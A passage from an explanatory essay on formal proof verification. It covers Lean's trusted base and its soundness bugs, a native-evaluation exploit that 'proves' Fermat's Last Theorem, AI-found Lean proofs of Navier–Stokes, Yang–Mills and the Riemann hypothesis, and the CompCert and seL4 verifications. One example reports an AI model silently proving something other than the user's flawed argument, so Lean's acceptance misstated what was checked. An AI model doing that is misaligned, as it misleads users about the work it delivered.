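- The logic itself. If its rules allow a contradiction, a perfect checker will accept false statements.
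- The proof kernel, which has to apply those rules correctly.
- The compiler that turned the kernel into machine code, and the hardware and operating system it runs on.
- The human reading of the statement. The kernel has no way of telling whether a formula means what its author intended.

With a SAT certificate, as in the order-10 work, readers must also trust the translation into clauses. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) distinguishes the design of the encoding from the program that carries it out, and describes the design as impossible to guarantee formally. This is ultimately right, because somebody has to compare a formal text with an idea, but the risk of error can be reduced. For *Erdős-Gyárfás Balanced Five-Colorings* (2026), the researchers wrote a second encoder that rebuilds the clauses from their definitions, and compared its output with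 that of the first. They also list each component that must be trusted, and acknowledge that they did not formally verify the programs that check the encoding and the certificates.

Lean's developers have written the most practical guide to these risks. The reference manual from Lean describes four levels of checking, each of which relies on less than the one before:

| Check | What it adds | What the user still assumes |
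|---|---|---|
| Double tick in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem | The imported files have no gaps or bad axioms |
| List of axioms | Shows gaps and extra assumptions anywhere in the proof | The authors of the imported files are honest |
| lean4checker | Replays the saved proofs through the kernel | Nobody has tampered with the saved files or the computer |
| comparator | Builds the proof in isolation, compares its statement with a trusted copy and can use a second kernel | The logic, the isolation and comparator are sound, the kernels do not all fail together, and the trusted copy is right |

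Comparing the statements matters because Lean lets users define their own notation. A dishonest author could make a trivial theorem look like a famous one, and the kernel would correctly accept it.

### Native evaluation and the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Kernels are slow at arithmetic, as the inequalities in the Kepler proof showed. Lean has a shortcut called native evaluation, which compiles the calculation into ordinary machine code, runs it, and adds the answer as an axiom, a statement the kernel accepts without proof.

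The shortcut makes the trusted base much larger. It adds the Lean compiler, which the official kernel does not need because it is written in C++. It also adds every library function for which someone has written a fast version to replace the logical definition. If any fast version gives a different answer from the definition it replaces, a user may be able to prove something false.

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published an example in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, involving a faulty function that cuts a slice out of a piece of text. The researchers asked for a one-byte slice starting at an extremely high position, far beyond the end of the text. The function's logical definition gives an empty result, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean therefore proved by ordinary evaluation that the slice was empty, and by native evaluation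 that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". Any statement follows from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor displayed its usual ticks next to the result.

The kernel had checked the proof correctly, but the proof relied on a false axiom. The trick was visible in the list of axioms, which included an extra entry from native evaluation. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has added a separate axiom for each native calculation, so a reader can see exactly which calculations are assumed to be correct in a proof. External checkers cannot confirm such proofs because they have no access to the compiler.

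Lean users disagree about how much this should count against the method. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, does not allow native evaluation with the native_decide tactic. Mirek Olšák argued in a discussion that included the mathematician Thomas Bloom (Bloom and Olšák, 2025) that Lean should eventually treat the tactic as trusted, though he acknowledged that it relies on much more code, some of which can be buggy. The Fermat example supports Mathlib's caution. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report, but took five days to remove the disagreement between the two definitions. A user who has to trust all such pairs of definitions cannot know how many others disagree.

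### How often checkers have been wrong

Soundness bugs have turned up in nearly every major proof assistant. In his Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Isabelle's creator, Paulson, acknowledges that Isabelle has had them and that, for all he knows, someone will find a monstrous new one tomorrow. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs. According to Mario Carneiro, who wrote Lean4Lean, a second checker for Lean, repeated news of such bugs in Rocq was one reason Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel.

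People looking for these bugs try to construct a proof of False, the statement that is never true, because a kernel that accepts one will accept a proof of any statement. In March 2026 Tristan Stérin had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, search several proof kernels for a way to do this. That summer several soundness bugs in Lean's own kernel came to light.

Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, and the Lean team fixed it in version 4.32.1 on 22 July. Lean allows "opaque" definitions, whose contents the rest of a proof cannot use. The kernel checked that ordinary definitions and theorems contained no free variables, which are names that nothing has introduced, but it did not check opaque definitions for them. According to the release note (Lean, 2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such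 a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Proofs checked with comparator were safe.

This is reassuring for people who use comparator. It also means that Lean's everyday mode lacks the guarantee in Milner's design that no code outside the kernel can create a false theorem.

Six days later, Lean 4.32.2 fixed the bug behind a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that two checkers had accepted (Lean, 2026). Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean, said the bug was in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying theory, according to extracts from his account posted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

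By version 4.33.0, on 10 August, the notes from Lean (2026) identified five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five could get past comparator if the user relied on Lean's official kernel alone. Two involved nested inductive types, which are data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel has complicated parts like this even though its designers tried to keep it small.

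The Lean Kernel Arena gives a rough comparison between checkers. It ran each of its 36 entries on 97 invalid proofs, and nine entries accepted at least one. The official kernel accepted none. However, its developers can see the tests and fix whatever fails, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that the kernel is free of bugs nobody has thought to test for.

None of this gives an error rate. Five bugs in one release may mean that more people, with better tools, were looking. The risk also varies between proofs. A mathematician's honest mistake is unlikely to be one that a kernel bug would let through, so a bug can remain for years without doing harm. A program that searches for anything the kernel will accept is much more likely to find the bug, whether or not anyone intended it to. Lean's manual therefore classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, along with code written to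 deceive the user.

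## Proofs found by AI that nobody has read in full

In autumn 2026, three claims tested whether mathematicians would accept a result based on a Lean check. They concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, Yang–Mills theory and the Riemann hypothesis, each the subject of a Millennium Prize Problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. AI models had found all or much of each argument, and when each claim was announced, nobody was known to have read its argument in full.

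### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether it can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official text lists four statements, and a proof of any one would settle the problem. In statements A and B, flows with no outside force stay smooth, while in C and D, a flow can break down even though the force acting on it is smooth.

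OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found its proof. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, it set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, showed them that solution, and passed useful ideas from one group to another. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI then used its GPT-6 Astra model to write and check a Lean version of the proof, which took another 17 hours.

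The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its energy stays finite throughout. OpenAI published the paper and the Lean code on 8 September. The company said that the paper and code established statements C and D, but that it did not intend to claim the prize.

John D. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) compares the 17 hours with a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a working week. Cook supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page paper would need 132,800 hours of human work, or about 65 years for one person. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even at the textbook rate the job would take one person more than three years.

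Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, however, mathematicians were still trying to follow the proof when leading figures in the field met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October. Many there complained that AI companies had flooded mathematics with almost impenetrable papers.

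On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate. They had not released it when Hindustan Times covered the paper later that month, so outsiders could not yet repeat the whole check.

### When the Lean code and the paper differ

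OpenAI described its Lean code as a formalisation of the results in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the code with the paper and found that their arguments differ in at least two places.

An AI model can easily produce a proof that nobody has read in full when it translates a written proof into Lean. The model starts with a theorem already stated in Lean and uses the written proof as a guide. It revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it. The process doesn't test whether the accepted proof follows the written one, and if the written proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding another.

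In a simple example from Bastounis and colleagues, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the user's proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took Lean's acceptance to mean that the user's proof was correct would have been misled.

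The first mismatch between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version is in a lemma about derivatives. The paper claims that a bound on m + 4 derivatives of one function gives a bound on m derivatives of another. The Lean version requires a bound on m + 5, so it proves slightly less. The paper's argument uses a series whose terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, while the Lean argument uses a fourth power, and the faster shrinkage requires one more derivative.

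The second mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper states the bound using one measure of the fluid's speed, but the Lean version also needs a measure of how sharply the speed changes from place to place. The extra measure comes from an easier theorem that the Lean proof uses instead of the published theorem cited in the paper. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's bound might fail at a negligible set of moments.

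These differences are modest, and human formalisers make similar changes. Flyspeck's formal proof also differed from the published one, but Hales had written out the new argument for people to read. Readers of OpenAI's paper, however, could reasonably have assumed that Lean had checked the text they were reading.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Hindustan Times reported, and OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but the 166-page paper needs ordinary refereeing. A mathematician who wants to reuse one of the paper's lemmas cannot assume that Lean has verified it.

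Bastounis and colleagues also present a much broader theorem about the ambiguities that a translator has to resolve in mathematical writing. Some of these depend on unsolved mathematics. For example, "the smallest even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes" describes a number only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. According to the theorem, resolving such ambiguities in general is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. No algorithm can do this for every program.

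The theorem rules out a perfect method for all possible texts. It does not estimate how often a translator will go wrong on a real paper, and a competent mathematician can read most of a real paper without settling any open conjecture. The theorem also does not explain the mismatches in OpenAI's work, which Bastounis and colleagues found by comparing particular passages with lines of code. They expect to find substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's proof about fluids without viscosity as well, but have examined it only preliminarily.

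### The Yang–Mills proof and its committee

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces. Solving the prize problem requires proving that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved the first of these.

OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists led by David Gross and let them decide when to release it. But it published the AI output for the mathematics and computer science results it announced on the same day as the proof, as Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* explains. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a physics blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, quotes the company's announcement, which dates the written proof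 to 9 September and the end of the Lean work to 16 October. The blog's author became the most persistent critic of the claim.

The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. A group of mathematicians, formed to advise OpenAI on publishing its results, called for the proof to be released at once.

On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They published the code but withheld the written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand". They therefore relied on Lean to check the reasoning. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official description of the problem, called the proof a "very important milestone".

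The Columbia blogger disputed the claim but did not argue that Lean had made a mistake. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* quotes a sentence from the official description, by Witten and Arthur Jaffe, that excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit by other means. A compactness argument shows that some of the approximations in a sequence must approach a limit. For example, any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 has a subsequence that approaches some value, but this does not tell you which value. Similarly, a proof can show that a limiting theory exists without showing that it behaves as a physical theory should.

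If the blogger is right, the Lean proof could be flawless and still not solve the first part of the prize problem. Witten's praise and Jaffe's place on the committee count against the objection, since Witten and Jaffe wrote the sentence. But the sentence is explicit, and a general endorsement does not answer the objection. Answering it would require comparing the properties that the Lean theorem establishes for the limit with those in the official description.

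*The Shepherds Release the Flock* reports that the committee later released the 1,147 pages and its assessments in response to criticism. The blogger thinks the assessments of the pure Yang–Mills work mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims, and that the assessments of OpenAI's more ambitious claims about other physical theories are highly incomplete. The secrecy had achieved little by then, because within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to derive their own written explanations from it.

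### A Riemann hypothesis proof with no paper

On 20 November, Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be.

Alpöge had worked on the proof for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarises his four-page note. He began with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Near the end, Alpöge wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". He warned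 that his description of Claude's parts, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

Alpöge published no written proof, only about 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading them at one line a minute, without sleeping, would take about 32 years. He said a machine-written draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, though he later apologised for a joke about that figure, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

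The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. They based this on four criteria, which match questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted eight days before Alpöge's announcement, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out:

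1. The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and no other.
4. The proof is valid and does not exploit a fault in Lean.

### Checking the statement

The first criterion is the only one that software cannot settle. Someone who knows the mathematics has to read the formal statement and confirm that it expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

In this case the statement is short, and it was in Mathlib before Alpöge announced his proof. In words, for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. Riemann already knew that the negative even numbers are zeros. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function becomes infinite there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

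Besides reading that sentence, a reader has to check the definition of the zeta function. The usual formula, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, has a finite total only when the real part of s is greater than 1. If a careless author used the formula there and set the function to 1 everywhere else, it would have no zeros. The formal hypothesis would then be trivially true, and a kernel would accept the proof. Mathlib rules this out with theorems showing that its zeta function agrees with the formula wherever the formula works, and is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, apart from its value at 1.

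A statement that experts have used and examined for other purposes is much safer than one written just for the proof at hand. In January 2026, in the same chat archive as the exchange between Bloom and Olšák, Lean users discussed a claimed Navier–Stokes proof that relied on somebody's Lean version of the prize problem. One of them, Tomas Skrivan, remembered the source as mostly AI-generated and full of issues. He thought the statement was wrong, in which case even a correct proof of it would not have solved the prize problem.

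The first criterion is therefore stronger for some results than for others. To check the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a number theorist can compare one sentence and one well-known function with a textbook. The existence of a physical theory takes far more definitions to state, and the dispute over the Yang–Mills result is about whether its statement is correct. A correctly stated result may still be unimportant. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* and other coverage could take the importance of the Riemann hypothesis for granted, but when OpenAI announced ten Lean-checked results in the summer, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that mathematicians would still have to judge whether each of them mattered.

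### Checking the code

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks relevant to the other three criteria. The table shows their status late on 20 November, as recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The "exported proof" is a 62-gigabyte file containing the low-level proof as plain data.

| Check | Applied to | Result |
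|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 175,187 source files | No errors |
| List of axioms | Five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Official kernel, one file at a time | 175,187 compiled files | Accepted all |
| lean4lean | 175,187 compiled files | Accepted all, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| nanoda, a kernel written in Rust | Exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes |
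| con-leche | Exported proof | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| con-leche, comparing statements | Five theorems and a trusted copy | All matched |
| comparator | Exported proof and a trusted copy | Statements and axioms passed, kernels still running |
| Official kernel | Exported proof | Still running |
| Older versions of con-leche and con-ron | Exported proof | Gave no verdict because they did not support one feature |

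For the second criterion, dozens of people had compiled the code by 21 November and obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland also confirmed that his 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored library. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reported that by 22 November someone had rebuilt the project on a machine with no network connection and reproduced the exported file byte for byte.

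The third criterion guards against code that compiles but proves something else. The community wrote a separate file that states the theorem and imports only Mathlib. Both comparator and con-leche confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the one in that file. His code also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland's comparison covered that version, but the joint statement certifies only the original.

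For the fourth criterion, the community ran several checkers on the exported proof, where malicious code in the source files could not interfere. A formal proof that assumes set theory also shows that neither con-leche nor con-ron will ever accept a proof of a false statement. This formal proof addresses the risk of a flaw in Lean's logic itself, which the other kernels would share.

The joint statement lists the official kernel and con-ron among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Sutherland's log records no result from either. ENTER.CO reported that two official-kernel runs were still in progress on 22 November. Other people may have finished their own runs. The discrepancy is small, since the official kernel had already accepted every file separately and two other checkers had accepted the whole export.

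Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool based on the same family of models that found the proof. This overlap makes it important that others can repeat the checks. He published the files and commands, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the fastest check in under four minutes. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science.

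Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. The article leaves out the possibility of a mistake in the theorem's statement, which every checker would miss, but such a mistake is very unlikely here. The evidence for the theorem is stronger than for most published mathematics, which usually depends on a few referees.

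A second proof was announced on the same day, a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and shared with other mathematicians months earlier. Torres writes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours of its release. Mathematicians were still working through it after the Lean community had certified Alpöge's proof.

### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

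James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99 per cent sure of Alpöge's proof, the Hindustan Times reported. The Kepler referees took years to reach a similar figure. But few mathematicians had doubted the Riemann hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard said, and the Lean code does not show why.

Traditionally, a proof both established a result and explained why it was true, because the only way to check it was to follow its reasoning. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University described how this has changed in comments carried by HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*. A mathematician who has checked a paper line by line should deeply understand why the result is true, but now that a computer has done the checking, the mathematician still has to work to understand it.

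Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago teaches his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." Calegari used the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. He said Alpöge had found the right volume and taken it off the shelf, and had not claimed to have written it in the traditional sense.

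Conrad and Calegari disagree about what an author owes to readers, and neither objection affects whether the theorem is true. Calegari's position is easier to defend, because keeping the code private until Alpöge understood it would have delayed other people's attempts to explain it. The Yang–Mills committee similarly delayed outside scrutiny by holding back its manuscript. Alpöge has promised to write the argument out properly. He admits that the code "is full of garbage" and expects most of it to prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

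A certificate is also more useful for some theorems than for others. Mathematicians have proved many results that depend on the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised version, and a correct proof of the hypothesis would remove that condition whether or not anybody understood it. A certificate adds little for Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had already proved and understood. Claude agents produced a Lean proof of it in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code and 30,300 intermediate theorems. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard, who had been leading a project to formalise the theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

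A Lean check does not guarantee wider acceptance. A BBC report summarised in Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* found that researchers had less confidence in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof than in the Riemann proof, although both had Lean versions. Mathematicians received OpenAI's announcement more sceptically, partly because of allegations that the company had relied on other researchers' work more than it admitted. The allegations affect who deserves credit but are irrelevant to whether the equations can blow up.

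The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that a solution must appear in a qualifying publication and win general acceptance among mathematicians, and that at least two years must pass after publication. As of early December, no journal had published a complete written account of the proof, so the two years had not begun.

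## What is proved about a verified compiler or operating system

Programmers also use proof assistants to prove that software meets its specification. Two of the largest examples are CompCert, a compiler, and seL4, the core of an operating system.

### Why programmers have to trust compilers

A compiler translates the source code programmers write into machine code a processor can run. Hardly anyone reads the machine code. One line of source code can become several instructions, and an optimising compiler also reorders them and deletes calculations whose results the program never uses.

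Compilers sometimes miscompile a program, which means they turn correct source code into wrong machine code without reporting an error. Testing catches some of these mistakes because testers run the compiled program. Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, points out that the danger is greater when people rely on formal proofs, which are almost always about the source code. Because of a compiler bug, the properties they proved may not hold for the machine code that runs.

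Some makers of safety-critical software dealt with this by switching off all optimisations and reviewing the compiler's output by hand, which is expensive and makes the program slower. MTU, a German company, makes diesel engines for emergency generators at nuclear power stations. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues report in *CompCert* (2018) that the company used a well-established commercial compiler in which new bugs occasionally turned up. MTU's engineers had to assess each bug and sometimes change their own code to avoid it.

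### CompCert's theorem

CompCert compiles almost all of the C language. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at the French research institute Inria used Coq to write most of it and prove it correct. Their theorem is about a program's observable behaviour, meaning whether it finishes, runs for ever or goes wrong, and what inputs and outputs it exchanges with the outside world.

In words, suppose that CompCert compiles a program without reporting an error, and that the source program never does anything the C language leaves undefined. Every behaviour of the compiled program is then one that the source program allows. In symbols, with S for the source program, C for the compiled program and B for a behaviour:

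If Comp(S) = OK(C) and S is safe, then for every B, C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

"C ⇓ B" means that C can run with behaviour B, and "safe" means that no possible run of S goes wrong. Leroy worked with versions of the languages in which a program has only one behaviour for given inputs. He could then prove an easier statement in the other direction, that if S has behaviour B and B is not "going wrong", C also has behaviour B. Since C has only one behaviour, that behaviour must be B.

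The theorem does not require S and C to have the same behaviours, because the C language leaves some choices to the compiler. If a program adds the results of two functions, and one prints "a" while the other prints "b", the language allows the letters to be printed in either order. The compiled program must print both letters, but the compiler can choose one order.

The condition about undefined behaviour is a serious limit. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a program that has an array with two places, numbered 0 and 1, and writes to place 2. The write might land harmlessly in unused memory, or it might overwrite the address from which the program should continue, with unpredictable results. The compiler might also delete the write, because nothing reads the array afterwards. CompCert's theorem does not cover such programs, so MTU used a separate program, Astrée, to prove that its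 source code contained no such errors.

The theorem also permits a compiler to refuse a program. Leroy notes that a compiler rejecting every program would count as verified but be useless. Speed is not part of observable behaviour, so a compiled program could satisfy the theorem and still react too slowly. MTU calculated its worst-case running times with another tool.

### How a simulation proof works

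Leroy's team proved the theorem by comparing the source program and the compiled program as they run side by side. For the one-line program x = x + y, for example, the compiler might keep x at memory address 100 and y at address 104, and use two registers, A and B, which are fast storage slots inside the processor.

| | Before | What runs | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source program | x = 2, y = 3 | x = x + y | x = 5, y = 3 |
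| Compiled program | 100 holds 2, 104 holds 3 | Load 100 into A, load 104 into B, add B to A, store A at 100 | 100 holds 5, 104 holds 3 |

One source step corresponds to four machine steps. The two programs match when address 100 holds the value of x and address 104 holds the value of y. The proof has to show that, for all values of x and y, if the programs match before the source step, they match again after the four machine steps. The team wrote such a proof for every kind of step a program can take. If the programs also match at the start, they match after every source step, however long the run, and produce the same outputs.

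The hard part is defining "match". A good compiler lets two variables share a register if the program never needs both at once. A correct program compiled this way would fail if every variable had to match at every moment, so Leroy required a match only for variables whose current values the program might still read.

CompCert translates C in small stages, each with its own simulation proof. By 2018 it had 20 stages and 11 intermediate languages. If every stage preserves the program's behaviour, the whole translation does too.

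### Checking each translation separately

Translation validation is an alternative to proving the compiler correct. After each compilation, a second program called a validator compares the source with the output and accepts the output only if it can establish that they match. Developers can then make the compiler as complicated as they like and change it without writing a new proof. However, any validator will sometimes reject a correct translation, and it may also contain bugs.

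A proof can remove the risk of bugs in the validator. If someone proves that the validator accepts only correct translations, an unverified compiler combined with that validator gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler.

Leroy used this method inside CompCert to assign variables to registers. The task resembles colouring a map in which variables are countries, registers are colours, and two variables share a border if the program needs both at the same time. Unproved code searches for a colouring, and a short program that Leroy proved correct checks that no two neighbours have the same colour. If the check fails, compilation stops. Users have to trust only the checker, as with a SAT certificate.

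Framatome, a French nuclear company, also validates the step before compilation. Its engineers design reactor protection systems as diagrams of connected blocks, and a program converts the diagrams into C. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a validator that checks whether the C code contains exactly the blocks and connections in the diagram, and whether each block runs after the blocks that supply its inputs. The validator shares no code with the program that generates the C, because a fault in shared code could hide an error. CompCert compiles the C code only after the code passes validation.

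### seL4's proof

An operating system kernel (a different thing from a proof kernel) is the part of an operating system with full control of the hardware. A bug anywhere in it can undermine every program on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it leaves device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved in Isabelle that its C code follows an abstract specification. They connected three descriptions of the kernel, which differ in how much they leave open. Here is how each one chooses the next task for the processor:

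- The abstract specification allows any task that is ready to run, or an idle task.
- The executable specification searches lists of tasks in order of priority and takes the first one that is ready.
- The C code does the same search with the pointers and arrays that make it fast.

A lower description refines a higher one if the higher one allows everything the lower one can do. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. These were also simulation proofs, but they started from the more detailed side. Every step the C code can take must have a matching step that the specification permits.

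The proof covers every possible action by the programs running on seL4, including malicious ones. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, enters an endless loop or follows a null pointer.

Klein and colleagues admit that a cynic might say the proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and that it uses simpler ideas. That makes mistakes easier to spot but does not rule them out. The team later reduced this risk by proving general security properties, such as that a program cannot gain access rights it should not have.

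The 2009 proof went only as far as the C code and assumed that the GCC compiler translated it correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team extended the proof to the binary, the machine code that runs. They used translation validation, in which an automatic tool compares GCC's output with the meaning of the C code in the Isabelle proof. According to the team's blog, microkerneldude, this deals with compiler bugs and with the possibility that the compiler's developers and the kernel's developers understood C differently. The tool relies partly on SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers to handle arithmetic and similar problems. The team acknowledges that these give less assurance than Isabelle.

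### Effort, and bugs found along the way

| | CompCert | seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Size in 2009 | 42,000 lines of Coq | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly, 200,000 of Isabelle |
| Later size | 100,000 lines of Coq (2018) | 480,000 lines of Isabelle (2014) |
| Effort | About 3 person-years by 2009, 6 by 2018 | 2.2 person-years for the kernel, about 20 for the proof |

The figures for CompCert include the compiler itself, which made up 14 per cent of the Coq code in 2009. The seL4 team spent about 9 of its 20 person-years on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. It estimated that building and proving a similar kernel would take 8 person-years, twice the effort of building a conventional kernel with no proof.

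The work on seL4 also found many bugs. In the first stage, which connected the two specifications, the team made about 500 changes to them, roughly half of which fixed errors in the design or its algorithms. Before the second stage, student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had revealed 16 defects in the C code. The second-stage proof then revealed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or missed updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. In one place, the code tested for the wrong value when checking that no device interrupt was pending.

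Those numbers show that a kernel that works well enough for everyday use can still have many simple mistakes in it. They don't measure how much better proof is than testing, because the students were using the kernel rather than testing it systematically.

A proof also adds a lot of work to some later changes. Klein and colleagues added one small function to seL4 in a day and updated the proof in less than a week. Another change affected less than 5 per cent of the code but broke assumptions used throughout the proof, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

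### What each proof assumes

In 2009, Leroy listed four things that CompCert's users still had to trust: the formal definitions of C and assembly language, the unproved parts of the compiler, the tools that turned the Coq code into a working program, and Coq itself. He considered the definitions the most delicate, because somebody has to judge whether they match the C standard and how programmers use the language.

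The list of unproved parts has since shrunk. In 2014, CompCert gained a proved parser, the part that reads the source text. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions several parts that were still unproved, including code that simplifies some features of C before the proved stages, and code that expands memory copies into assembly instructions at the end. Berard and Kreckel describe a proved replacement for most of the memory-copy code. Together with a better ordering of variables, it made one slow part of Framatome's software run 1.9 times as fast, but the company had not yet added it to its product.

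CompCert's theorem ends at the assembly code, so the assembler, the linker and the processor all have to work correctly too. For seL4, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a longer list:

| Area | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors are correct |
| Hardware | It works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly |
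| Boot code | About 1,200 lines start the kernel in the right state |
| Virtual memory | The team identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to work normally |
| Direct memory access | Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly |
| Timing | Secrets do not leak through how long operations take (needed only for confidentiality) |

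The timing assumption is known to be false in general. The confidentiality proof is still valid for the channels in its model, but an attacker may be able to learn a secret by measuring delays. Whether the assumption about direct memory access holds depends on the product. A faulty network card could overwrite the kernel, for example, so anyone who builds a device with seL4 has to check the drivers for such hardware or restrict it some other way.

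### How far industry and regulators accept the proofs

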